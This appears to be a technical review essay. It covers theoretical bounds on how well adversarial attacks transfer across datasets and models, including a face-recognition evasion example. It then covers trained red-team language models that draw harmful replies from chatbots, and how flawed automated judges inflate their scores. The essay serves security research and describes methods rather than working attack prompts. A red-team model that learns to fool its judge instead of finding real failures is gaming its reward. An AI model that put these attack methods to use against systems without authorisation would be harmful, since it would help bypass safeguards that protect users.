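TV is very hard to estimate because the maximum is taken over every possible set. If two finite collections have no photograph in common, the set "photographs in the first collection" separates them perfectly, even if both came from the same distribution. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives this as one reason not to use TV. The other is that TV is too strict. For example, if two datasets differ only in how the files were compressed, TV can be close to 1 even if an attack works equally well on both.

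The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their even mixture, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that appeared in the fire-engine attack. With natural logarithms, JS runs from 0 to about 0.69, and it is 0.10 in the bird example. A small JS guarantees a small TV because TV ≤ √(2·JS), so TV is at most 0.45 in that example. But computing JS requires the probability of each input under P and Q, which nobody knows for photographs. JS also reaches its maximum as soon as the distributions stop overlapping, so it can't show whether they are slightly or completely different.

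Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only samples and a kernel, a function k that scores how alike two inputs are:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. MMD is small when inputs from different datasets are about as similar as inputs from the same one. It is easy to estimate by averaging over pairs, but the result depends on the kernel. In the example, MMD² is 0.32 if the kernel is 1 for two birds of the same species and 0 otherwise. If the kernel is instead 0.9 for a sparrow and an owl, because both are small brown birds, MMD² drops to 0.032, even though the attack still loses 24 points.

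The HΔH-divergence, the measure that Ben-David and colleagues use, replaces "every possible set" with a smaller collection. Let H be a set of classifiers with two possible outputs. Then

d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 · max |Pr_P[h ≠ h′] − Pr_Q[h ≠ h′]|

where the maximum runs over all pairs h, h′ in H. If H contains a rule that picks out owls and a rule that always answers no, those two disagree exactly on the owls, and the divergence is 0.8. If H contains only rules about brightness, and both species are equally bright, it is 0. The measure ignores any difference that the classifiers in H can't express. This is the right choice for studying those classifiers, but an attack may exploit something else.

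People usually estimate this divergence by training a dataset classifier, which guesses whether an image came from the source or the target. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction e of a sample with equal numbers from each, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). In the bird example, the best guess is "target" for every owl and "source" for every sparrow. These guesses are wrong for 50% of the source birds and 10% of the target birds, so e is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.8.

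A dataset classifier is usually a neural network, so it has adversarial examples of its own. In *Multi-step domain adaptation by adversarial attack to H∆H-divergence* (2022), Asadulaev, Panfilov and Filchenkov altered source images in seven small steps until such a network classified them as target images. They did this to make better training data, and it often worked. For one method, accuracy on one pair of digit datasets rose from 24.4% to 42.6%, though it fell slightly for some other pairs and methods. When a dataset classifier is used to compare perturbed images, tiny changes to the images can alter its output.

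### The bound for ordinary classifiers

The best-known result that connects such a gap with performance is the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. For a classifier h with error rate err_P(h) on the source and err_Q(h) on the target,

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ

where λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve. If the source error is 0.05, the divergence 0.20 and λ 0.08, the target error is at most 0.23.

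The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Pr_Q[h ≠ h*].
2. By the definition of the divergence, h and h* disagree at most ½ d_HΔH more often on the target than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so Pr_P[h ≠ h*] ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h*).

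Adding these up gives the bound, because err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*) is λ.

The result assumes two classes and independent samples from each distribution. It allows the labelling rule to differ between the datasets, since λ accounts for any conflict. But measuring λ requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of it wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier.

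Estimating the divergence from m unlabelled examples per dataset adds another term to the bound:

4√((2d · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifiers in H are, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The researchers tested their ideas on product reviews, using linear classifiers with d = 1,601 and at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 9, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews of each type.

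They treated λ as negligible, estimated the divergence with a dataset classifier, and checked whether the general pattern held. They did not intend the bound as a numerical forecast at this scale. With clothing reviews as the target, sources that were further away by this estimate led to higher error. This result is encouraging for ranking possible sources, but it comes from testing sentiment classifiers on a handful of product types, where one good classifier for all products probably exists.

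### Why a small gap isn't enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether a better method could remove the need for one of the bound's terms. Their example can be set up with 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source, all with label 0, and the even-numbered points are the target, all with label 1. The classifiers in H are thresholds, which assign 1 to points below a cutoff and 0 to points above it.

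Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them, and any interval holds nearly equal numbers of odd and even points. The share of all odd points that fall in an interval never differs from the share of all even points by more than 1 in 500, so the HΔH-divergence is at most 0.004. Yet a threshold that classifies every source point correctly misclassifies all the target points, or all but one. TV is 1, because one dataset contains only odd points and the other only even points. MMD with a smooth kernel much wider than the spacing would be close to 0.

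The bound still holds, because no threshold does well on both datasets and so λ is nearly 1. But nobody can measure λ without target labels.

The theorems generalise this example to any method that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. For any such method, there are cases with a tiny divergence, and others with a tiny λ but a large divergence, in which it mislabels at least half the target data with probability at least one half. These failures occur even under covariate shift, the common assumption that any given input has the same label in both datasets. The proof uses two targets that look identical to the learner but have opposite labels, so a method that does well on one must do badly on the other.

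The researchers also examined reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble target examples. Suppose the source covers the line from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and the target covers only the part above 0.9. If the target's labels are all 1, reweighting cuts the target error of the threshold that best fits the source data from 100% to about 0. If they are all 0, reweighting raises that error from 0 to about 100%. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it can't tell whether reweighting will help. Adapting an attack model by favouring source images that resemble unlabelled target images carries a similar risk.

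These worst cases don't show that a small gap is usually misleading. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner later found settings in which unlabelled target data provably help, although the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the space of possible inputs grows.

### A bound for attacks

A similar bound for attacks takes only two steps. Let P be the source distribution, Q the target distribution, S the surrogate and V the victim. Write s(M, D) for the share of inputs from distribution D on which a fixed attack model succeeds against model M. Changing the data first and the model second gives

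s(S, Q) ≥ s(S, P) − TV(P, Q)

s(V, Q) ≥ s(S, Q) − Pr_Q[the attack works on only one of S and V]

The first line holds because the inputs on which the attack fools S form a set, and P and Q can't differ by more than TV on any set. The second holds because every input on which the attack fools S but not V is one on which the models differ. Together,

s(V, Q) ≥ s(S, P) − TV(P, Q) − Pr_Q[the attack works on only one of S and V]

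Suppose the attack fools the surrogate on 90% of source images, the total variation distance between the source and target distributions is 0.10, and the attack fools either the surrogate or the victim, but not both, on 25% of target images. Then it fools the victim on at least 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.25 = 0.55 of target images.

Success here must depend only on the input and the model. The fooling rate qualifies because it only compares a model's outputs before and after the change. If success depends on the correct label, P and Q must be distributions of labelled images. The 90% should also be measured on source images that the attack model didn't train on. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) gives a similar bound for ordinary classifiers, with TV plus the average disagreement between the source and target labelling rules.

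Nobody can measure the last term without access to the victim. Two victims that look the same from outside could have very different values for it. A few hundred queries would be enough to estimate it, but the same queries would also measure the success rate directly.

The TV term has the opposite problem. Estimating any gap between P and Q takes a sample from Q, and an attacker who has one can simply run the attack on those images against the surrogate. That gives s(S, Q) itself, to within about 2.5 points for 1,000 images if the true rate is 80%. The exact relationship is then

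s(V, Q) = s(S, Q) − lost + gained

where "lost" is the share of images on which the attack works only on the surrogate, and "gained" the share on which it works only on the victim. If the 25% consists of 20 points lost and 5 gained, success is 0.80 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.65. A discrepancy measure adds nothing to this calculation. It could be useful only as an empirical predictor, if small gaps between datasets tended to go with small losses between models.

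Dataset classifiers have a further limitation. If A is the set of images that the classifier assigns to the target, its accuracy on a balanced sample is

1 − e = ½ + ½(Q(A) − P(A)) ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P, Q)

so TV ≥ 1 − 2e. An error of 0.45 shows that TV is at least 0.10, but TV might be 0.60, and the guarantee in the example would then fall from 0.55 to 0.05. In the odd-and-even example, a threshold has an error of almost 0.5 although TV is 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own estimate, which is a lower bound on the divergence where the theorem needs an upper one. A dataset classifier can therefore show that two datasets are far apart, but its failure to separate them guarantees nothing.

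A large gap doesn't mean the attack will fail, either. Almost any image network could learn to separate paintings from photographs, so TV between them is presumably close to 1 and the bound for attacks guarantees nothing. Yet the 2019 generator trained on paintings fooled its own surrogate on nearly every photograph.

### The same data, very different success

The clearest evidence that the data gap isn't enough to predict success comes from experiments with no gap. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained a surrogate and 100 victims on the same MNIST images with the same architecture and training method, varying only the random starting weights. They made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 test digits and tried them on every victim.

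On average, the altered digits fooled a victim 8% of the time, and 2% of the time the victim chose the same wrong class as the surrogate. All of them fooled the surrogate by construction, and the total variation distance was 0, so the bound is exact here (1 − 0 − 0.92 = 0.08). The drop from 100% to 8% came entirely from disagreement between the surrogate and the victims, which differed only by chance.

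When Katzir and Elovici replaced the victims with 100 random forests, which combine many decision trees, the same altered digits succeeded 74% of the time. The source and target data were the same, so no measure that compares only datasets could have predicted both 8% and 74%.

The attack in this experiment makes the effect look larger than usual. It searches along the surrogate's decision boundary, so its adversarial examples only just fool the surrogate, and small differences in a victim's boundary can make them fail. Stronger attacks push images further across the boundary. But the bird generator also did far more damage to one of its three victims than to the other two on the same photographs.

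Katzir and Elovici's main argument concerns single examples rather than averages. They imagine someone who wants to get past an airport's face-recognition system and can't risk detection. An 80% chance of success is unacceptable to that person, who needs to know whether one particular image will fool one particular system. An altered image fools a system only if one of the system's decision boundaries separates it from the original. Those boundaries depend on the training data, the algorithm and the random starting weights, and outsiders don't know those weights. Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting the result for a single example is practically impossible without the system's internal parameters.

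To support this, they trained two surrogates on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, and made matching adversarial examples on each. The two sets gave the same result against a victim 80% of the time for untargeted success and 82% for targeted success. When they excluded examples that fooled no victim, agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

Agreement falls partly because excluding shared failures removes only agreements and keeps every disagreement. Suppose the two sets agree in 80 of 100 cases, and 73 of those agreements are shared failures. Without the shared failures, they agree in 7 of 27 cases, or 26%. The lower figures show that one surrogate's successes are a poor guide to another's, but the higher figures are just as relevant to an attacker who wants to avoid failure.

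Some of their results also suggest that averages are easier to predict than single outcomes. In the MNIST experiment, an example's success rate over the 100 victims had a standard deviation of only 0.02 among versions of the same digit, compared with 0.18 over all examples. Some digits were easier to attack than others, a few with average success rates of 80% or more, and an attacker could find them by training a few dozen networks of their own. This helps an attacker who can choose the starting image, but not a traveller who has to start from their own face. It also works only for victims of the kind the attacker trained, since the correlation between an example's success against the neural networks and against the random forests was just 0.24.

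Katzir and Elovici are right that an attacker can't be certain an attack will succeed. But their conclusion that such attacks are not much of a threat doesn't follow for attackers who can tolerate failures, such as a spammer who sends a million messages and cares only about the average success rate.

### Rehearsing on simulated victims

If the missing term depends on the victim, an attacker can try to estimate it on stand-in models. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2018) proposed this in *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints*, for attackers who can't query a system and have far less training data than its owner. They reasoned that an attack from small models on a medium-sized one should give some idea of how an attack from medium-sized models on a large one will perform.

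Their own tests allow a rough check. They trained face-recognition models on about 60,000, 600,000 and 1.9 million photographs, each time using four surrogates with the same architecture as the victim. A dodging attack succeeds if the system fails to recognise the person, and an impersonation attack succeeds if the system mistakes them for a particular other person.

| Architecture | Attack | Rehearsal: 60,000 against 600,000 | Real case: 600,000 against 1.9 million |
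|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Dodging | 71.2% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-101 | Impersonation | 14.5% | 17.5% |
| GoogLeNet | Dodging | 69.4% | 79.0% |
| GoogLeNet | Impersonation | 13.3% | 16.2% |
| VGG-16 | Dodging | 66.7% | 77.0% |
| VGG-16 | Impersonation | 12.9% | 16.3% |

The rehearsal's estimates were too low by about 10 points for dodging and 3 for impersonation, whatever the architecture. An error that consistent would be easy to correct, but part of it may come from the ratio of the victim's data to each surrogate's, which was ten to one in the rehearsal and only about three to one in the real case. All the photographs came from one collection, so the rehearsal covers a difference in the amount of data but not in its source. The attacker also knew the victim's architecture.

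Tang and colleagues worked out a correction for single examples. The attacker trains simulated victims on the available data and measures the distance each one assigns to two face photographs. This distance is 1 − |cos|, where cos is the cosine similarity of the model's internal representations of the two faces. The attacker then fits a curve to how errors in this distance shrink with more training data, extends the curve to the size of the real system's training set, and treats the difference as normally distributed.

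Suppose a simulated victim trained on about 1.5 million photographs measures a distance of 0.60 between an altered photograph and the original, and dodging requires a distance above 0.50. For a victim trained on 4 million photographs, Tang and colleagues found that the difference between the two victims' distances averaged 0.0163, with a standard deviation of 0.1001. Subtracting that average gives a predicted distance of 0.5837, with about an 80% chance of exceeding 0.50. If the simulated victim had been trained on only about 62,000 photographs and measured the same distance, the average difference would be 0.0371, with a standard deviation of 0.1225, and the chance would fall to about 70%.

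The forecast is probably too optimistic because the correction comes from ordinary photographs. Attackers select adversarial examples that exploit errors in the models they have, and a different model is likely to share fewer of those errors than an average correction implies. Tang and colleagues later attacked commercial systems, so they could have compared forecasts with results, but they published no such comparison.

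The masked attack of Richards and colleagues also uses a stand-in for the victim, but to provide a lower bound rather than a forecast. Both approaches replace an unknown disagreement with a known one, and they work only if the stand-in resembles the victim in the ways that affect the attack.

### Tests of other predictors

Few studies have directly compared a gap between datasets with attack success. Richards and colleagues did so and found mixed correlations between overlap and success. *Learn2Weight* (Datta, 2022) also made this comparison, using attacks on classifiers that label product reviews as positive or negative. The attacker trained a surrogate on reviews of a different product type and changed words in those reviews until the surrogate misclassified them. One measure of similarity was the overlap between the two vocabularies, which an attacker can calculate without access to the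 victim.

| Victim trained on | Attack built on | Shared vocabulary | Accuracy, unaltered reviews | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Magazines | 0.455 | 74.5% | 39.5% |
| Books | Baby products | 0.381 | 72.6% | 39.8% |
| Books | DVDs | 0.255 | 64.6% | 42.1% |
| Magazines | Baby products | 0.381 | 67.3% | 34.3% |
| Magazines | DVDs | 0.345 | 66.3% | 36.6% |
| Magazines | Books | 0.260 | 73.9% | 38.1% |
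| Baby products | Books | 0.270 | 62.4% | 36.5% |
| Baby products | Magazines | 0.260 | 66.5% | 40.1% |
| Baby products | DVDs | 0.255 | 65.2% | 38.6% |

Datta concludes that attacks from more similar domains are stronger. For a given victim, the source that shared more vocabulary with it left lower accuracy in eight of the nine possible comparisons, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But many of the differences are small, and the result depends on how success is measured. If success is the drop from the victim's accuracy on unaltered reviews of the same type, shared vocabulary gives the right order in only four of the nine comparisons. This calculation is rough because the attack used only reviews that its own surrogate had classified correctly.

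Judging by final accuracy also makes attacks built on the victim's own product type look weakest, even though they have no gap between distributions. These attacks left accuracies of 52.5% to 63.2%, higher than any cross-domain attack in the table did, because the victims started from 88% to 96% on reviews of that type.

Datta also used transfer loss, the extra error the victim model makes on unaltered reviews from the other domain. An outsider can't calculate it without access to the victim model.

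A larger gap between altered images and normal images of their class seems to help the attacker, even if a larger gap between source and target data goes with less success. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning a surrogate so that following its gradient would push images away from their class's distribution, on the theory that all classifiers struggle with unusual inputs. An independent detector rated the resulting images as more unusual than those from a standard attack, and success against other models improved, by up to 40% in some cases. A study that compares altered source images with clean target images measures both gaps together.

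Other researchers compare models rather than datasets. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) runs the same inputs through two networks and scores the similarity of their internal responses from 0 to 1, as *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) explains. This is closer to the term that data measures miss. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested CKA on many convolutional networks, in the hope that designers could estimate a new network's vulnerability from its similarity to existing ones. Complex networks such as DenseNet had lower similarity scores but were more vulnerable to transferred attacks, the reverse of what one would expect if similarity were the main cause of transfer. CKA also needs the victim's internal responses, and anyone who has those can run the attack instead of estimating whether it will work.

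An attacker can always measure how robust the surrogate is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong attack and grouped them into ten bands. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. If each correlation was calculated from ten points, values of that size could easily arise by chance.

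### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies shows whether estimating TV, JS, MMD or the HΔH-divergence beforehand can predict the average success of a trained attack model on a new dataset and victim. An experiment to test this would be large but would not need unusual methods.

A study could start with 20 image datasets that differ in subject, camera and classes. For each dataset, researchers would train nine classifiers, using three architectures and three sets of starting weights, and three attack generators, each against one of those classifiers. They would keep the perturbation budget fixed and measure success by the fooling rate throughout. Testing all 60 generators on all 180 classifiers would give 10,800 success rates, of which 10,260 involve a change of dataset. After training, each test only requires passing images through a generator and a classifier.

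Before running any attack, the researchers would calculate every discrepancy measure from unlabelled images and publish the settings, including MMD's kernel and the dataset classifier's architecture, so that they couldn't try kernels until one happened to fit. They would then use 15 of the datasets to fit a formula that predicts success from each measure, test it on pairs made from the other five, and repeat this with different splits. They would need to hold out whole datasets because the thousands of success rates come from only 20 datasets and are far from independent.

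Measures of the gap should be judged by whether they improve on two simpler predictors of success. One is the generator's success against its own surrogate on the target images, which requires the same unlabelled sample. The other is its success against a stand-in victim trained on a third dataset. MMD, for instance, would be worth measuring if adding it to these predictors reduced the average prediction error from 15 points to 8, but attackers and testers could skip it if it made no difference.

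The design would also show the limit on how well any measure that compares only datasets could predict success. All nine classifiers trained on a dataset have the same gap from a given source, so such a measure can't predict differences in success among them. If those differences account for most of the variation in success, as the results on MNIST and birds suggest they might, a better discrepancy measure wouldn't help much, and it would be more useful to work on simulating victims or obtaining a few queries.

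## Is adapting a red-team language model worth more than extra sampling?

Someone testing a chatbot with a limited number of attempts can keep sampling questions from an unchanged red-team model or use the chatbot's replies to adapt it. In attacks on image classifiers, using feedback from the target often meant that far fewer queries were needed. Published comparisons for language models also mostly favour adaptation when both methods get the same number of attempts. But the judge in these comparisons is usually another model, and its mistakes can inflate either method's score.

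### Training with a reward

Most trained red-team models use the loop that Perez and colleagues described in 2022, in which a judge's score for the victim's answer y becomes the red-team model's reward, R(y). Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective as finding the red-team model π that maximises

E[R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

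The first term rewards questions that draw harmful answers. The second, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting away from π_ref, an ordinary language model, which keeps the questions readable. Suppose one question earns a reward of 2.0, but the trained model is 20 times as likely to write it as the ordinary one. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3.0, so with β = 0.3 the penalty is 0.9 and the question scores 1.1. A question with a reward of 1.5 that both models are equally likely to write has no penalty, so training favours it.

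Any part of this setup can introduce a mismatch. A new victim answers the same questions differently. A new application gives the same victim different instructions and tools, which also changes its answers. A new kind of failure, such as insecure code instead of insults, needs a different R. R is usually a model trained on someone else's labelled data, so it may misjudge this victim's text.

Perez and colleagues' untrained model rarely succeeded, but it found 18,444 failures by asking half a million questions. The trained model succeeded 40% of the time, so it would need about 46,000 questions to find as many, though most of those questions would share a single word. A stronger penalty preserved more variety. At the strongest of three settings, the trained model's questions were about as diverse as those written by paid human testers and about as likely to draw offensive replies.

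Hong and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the objective, which rewards repeating an old success as much as finding a new one. They added a reward for questions unlike any that the red-team model had written earlier in training. This increased variety without lowering the success rate, which rose in some tests. They also found 196 prompts that led a Llama 2 chat model to give replies that a classifier labeled toxic. The same chat model had given no toxic replies to a fixed set of test prompts. The published examples weaken this result. In one, the reply is a polite explanation that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier rates it 94% likely to be toxic.

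### Building the judge from the victim's own outputs

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, argue that a ready-made judge limits what red-teaming can add. If a classifier can already recognise a failure, a developer can simply use it to filter the victim's outputs. Their method starts with only a rough idea of what failure looks like:

1. Explore: sample many outputs from the victim in the context where people will use it. Group them by the victim's internal activations and draw evenly from each group, so that unusual outputs are well represented.
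2. Establish: choose labels that suit these outputs, have people apply them, and train classifiers on the result.
3. Exploit: train the red-team model by reinforcement learning. The reward is the classifiers' confidence that an output is a failure, plus a bonus when the prompts in a batch differ from one another.

They first tried to elicit toxic text from GPT-2-xl, an early language model, using an existing toxicity classifier in place of the human labellers. Less than 1% of GPT-2-xl's ordinary sentences were toxic, but the share averaged 31% with prompts from the trained red-team model. Without the diversity bonus, the red-team model wrote prompts made up almost entirely of two words, and no replies were toxic.

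In a harder experiment, the researchers looked for false statements from a version of GPT-3. People labelled 20,000 of its statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The researchers had added the third label after finding that many statements were vague, obscure or matters of opinion. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 claims labelled true or false.

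| Judge's training data | Ordinary outputs judged false | Outputs under attack judged false | What the attack drew out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's statements with human labels | 30% | 74% | Text on political topics common in misinformation |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic or violent text, neither true nor false |

The CREAK attack did better by the classifiers' own counts, but Casper and colleagues saw no tendency for its outputs to be untrue. The red-team model had found a kind of text that the classifiers wrongly labelled as false. A tester could have spotted the problem before training any attack, because the CREAK classifiers labelled 61% of the victim's ordinary statements false, while people labelled only 22% false.

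This comparison changes both the statements and the set of labels. A third version kept the victim's statements and all three labels but had ChatGPT do the labeling. ChatGPT agreed with the human label on 54% of statements, and the red-team model again learned to fool the resulting classifiers. Sampling statements from the victim therefore wasn't enough without good labels.

Even the successful version provides only modest evidence. Its classifiers detected 44% of false statements in a validation set, and the 74% in the table comes from the same classifiers that supplied the reward. Many of the published outputs are sentence fragments that are hard to call true or false.

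### Goals held back from training

A judge built for one victim and one kind of failure may not work for others, so Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained their red-team model without one. They used 15 goals, mostly kinds of offensive language, and held back six related to code, such as getting the victim to recommend software packages that don't exist. A large language model turned the goals into specific assignments for the red-team model, 36,220 for training and 29,400 for testing on the held-back goals.

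The red-team model started as Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers trained versions of it against three victim models (Qwen3-8B itself, Gemma-3-12B and Mixtral-8x22B) and tested those versions on the first two.

| Red-team model | Success on training goals | Success on held-back goals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Trained, best in validation | 85% | 29.4% |
| Trained, best version against Qwen3-8B | not stated | 37.8% |

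Training added 51 points on familiar goals but only 8 to 17 on new ones. The two columns use different judges, so the gains are only roughly comparable. The version trained against Gemma did best in validation on familiar goals, but the version trained against Qwen3-8B did better on new goals. The choice of which model to train against made about as much difference as training itself, although the two versions may also have differed in other settings.

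Changing the victim between training and testing had no consistent effect. On the training goals, attacks learned against other victims worked less well on Gemma than on Qwen3-8B, but this pattern disappeared on the held-back goals.

Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the data, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier. A diversity bonus raised success on held-out goals in one setup but made training collapse in another.

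The purpose-built detectors for the held-back goals weren't used in training, so the red-team model couldn't learn to fool them, but these detectors made mistakes too. The malware detector only checked whether a reply contained code, and it missed some. For some held-back goals, both trained and untrained models scored zero because the assignments had drifted from what the detector tested for. The 29.4% and 37.8% are therefore evidence that some skill carries over, but not precise estimates of how much.

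### Adapting only the instructions

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) left the attacking language model frozen and trained a tiny network to choose its instructions. Each instruction combined one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics collected from the internet, giving about 670 million possible pairs. An earlier method had picked pairs at random.

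In each trial, the network estimates the likely reward μ and its uncertainty σ for each of 500 random pairs, then draws a score for each pair from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. It uses the pair with the highest score and learns from the result. A pair with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2 will outscore one with μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.05 about 31% of the time, so the network keeps trying pairs whose rewards are uncertain. A single setting controls how widely it explores.

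Each method got 10,000 trials per victim, including those the network used to learn:

| Victim | Random choice | Network, more exploration | Network, less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

These large gains shrink if the tester wants distinct failures. Against Llama-3-70B, the less exploratory network had about five times as many successes as random choice, but they covered 1,052 different requests, compared with 864 for random choice. The more exploratory network had about a third as many successes as the less exploratory one but covered 1,321 requests.

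The researchers also trained networks on one victim for 10,000 trials and used them on another for 5,000, without retraining. When trained on Llama-3-70B and used on Mistral-7B, the less exploratory network succeeded 55.5% of the time, almost as often as one trained on Mistral-7B. When trained on Mistral-7B and used on Llama-3-70B, it succeeded 25.4% of the time, well above random choice but far below the 45.0% of a network trained on Llama-3-70B.

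The comparison somewhat favors transfer, because the same-victim figures include early trials in which the network was still learning. This may be why the more exploratory network did better on Llama-3-70B after training on Mistral-7B (18.4%) than when it learned on Llama-3-70B directly (15.5%).

### The same number of attempts

A fair test gives the adapted and frozen red-team models the same number of attempts, including any attempts on the victim that the adapted model uses to learn. Repetition alone can greatly increase the chance of success, as it did when image attacks had forty tries. A frozen model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 70% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) of at least one success in 120 independent attempts. Comparing an adapted model's 120 attempts with a frozen model's single attempt would wrongly attribute this gain from repetition to adaptation. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues,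 2026) compared the two at 120 attempts each and reported average success rates of 72.4% with adaptation and 55.9% without it.

Extra sampling does little for goals that the frozen model almost never achieves. Suppose the model succeeds on 2% of attempts at one goal and never at another, an average of 1% per attempt. With 120 attempts, it has a 91% chance of achieving the first goal and no chance of achieving the second, for an average of 46%. If it succeeded on 1% of attempts at each goal, the average would be 70%. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that a red-team model trained against one victim also worked on six others. The untrained version failed completely on five of those six and reached a success rate of only 0.2% on the other, even with ten attempts.

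Feedback can also help without any change to the model's weights. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, compared a frozen attacker making independent attempts with the same attacker seeing the victim's response before writing each new attempt. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it received feedback, especially when there were many queries. Their trained model, GPT-Red, also beat the general-purpose GPT-5.5 at equal numbers of queries when both received feedback. Training seems to add something beyond feedback, though the two attackers may differ in other ways.

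Attempts used in advance, on other victims or goals, are harder to account for. In the NVIDIA study, three passes through 36,220 assignments would use nearly 109,000 attempts at one attempt each, and the training algorithm normally makes several. If training takes T attempts and raises the success rate from p₀ to p₁, the trained model catches up in total successes after n attempts of its own, where

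n · p₁ = (n + T) · p₀, so n = T · p₀ / (p₁ − p₀)

With T = 109,000 and the rise from 20.9% to 29.4% on held-out goals, n is about 268,000. A tester with only one chatbot to check might do better by sampling from the untrained model, but a company that tests every new version of its products could easily make up for the effort of training.

Reusing a red-team model is more likely to work if it was trained against several victims. GPT-Red trained against a varied population of victims so that it wouldn't overfit to one. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) likewise attributes another red-team model's good results on unseen victims to training across diverse ones. Developers can also reuse the attack prompts. In *Active Attacks* (2025), researchers collected 1,024 prompts by attacking a small model and used them in safety training for nine larger ones.

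*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes counting computation instead of attempts, because equal numbers of attempts can take different amounts of computation. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) split a fixed amount of computation in different ways between improving a prompt and sampling replies to it. More sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points, and many ways of improving the prompt barely changed how harmful the replies were. These attacks search for prompts and don't train a reusable red-team model, so the result doesn't show that training is a waste, but it does show that a frozen model needs to be given enough samples before anyone can say that adaptation beats it.

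### When the judge is wrong

More attempts produce more false successes as well as more real ones. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply, independently of the others, it has a 70% chance of flagging at least one in 120. Extra sampling finds these errors by chance, while training against the judge can steer the red-team model towards them, as happened with CREAK. Giving both methods the same number of attempts doesn't fix either problem.

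*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit that checked common judges against 6,642 human labels, covering four victim models and five attacks. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. In one comparison, an attack based on sampling up to 10,000 variants of a request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

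The audit makes judges look less accurate than they would be in ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That leaves out most plain refusals and other easy cases. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a small study in which another judge, HarmBench, agreed with people 82% of the time. In the audit, HarmBench's accuracy was as low as 45% on one victim's replies to unaltered requests. Both figures can be right, because a judge's accuracy depends on the replies it is given. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that researchers commonly validate their judges separately and often on different data, which makes such figures hard to compare.

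These errors also affect the case for extra sampling. Beyer and colleagues scored replies with StrongREJECT, so false positives may account for some of the 37 points.

A tester can check for this by having people review some of the successes from each model. Suppose an adapted model scores 60% and a frozen one 45%. If people confirm 60% of the adapted model's successes and 80% of the frozen one's, both corrected rates are 36%, so adaptation shows no advantage.

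### When red-teaming finds nothing

If a red-team model makes 10,000 independent attempts and finds no failures, and the judge is always right, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. At a rate of 0.03%, a million conversations could still contain about 300 failures.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of questions the red-team model writes. Perez and colleagues describe finding no failures as evidence of low risk on the distribution of tested cases, and warn that a flawed classifier can miss failures. If adaptation has narrowed the model to one pattern, thousands more attempts provide little evidence about failures on anything else users might ask. A broad sample from the frozen model may then be more informative, even if it finds fewer failures per attempt.

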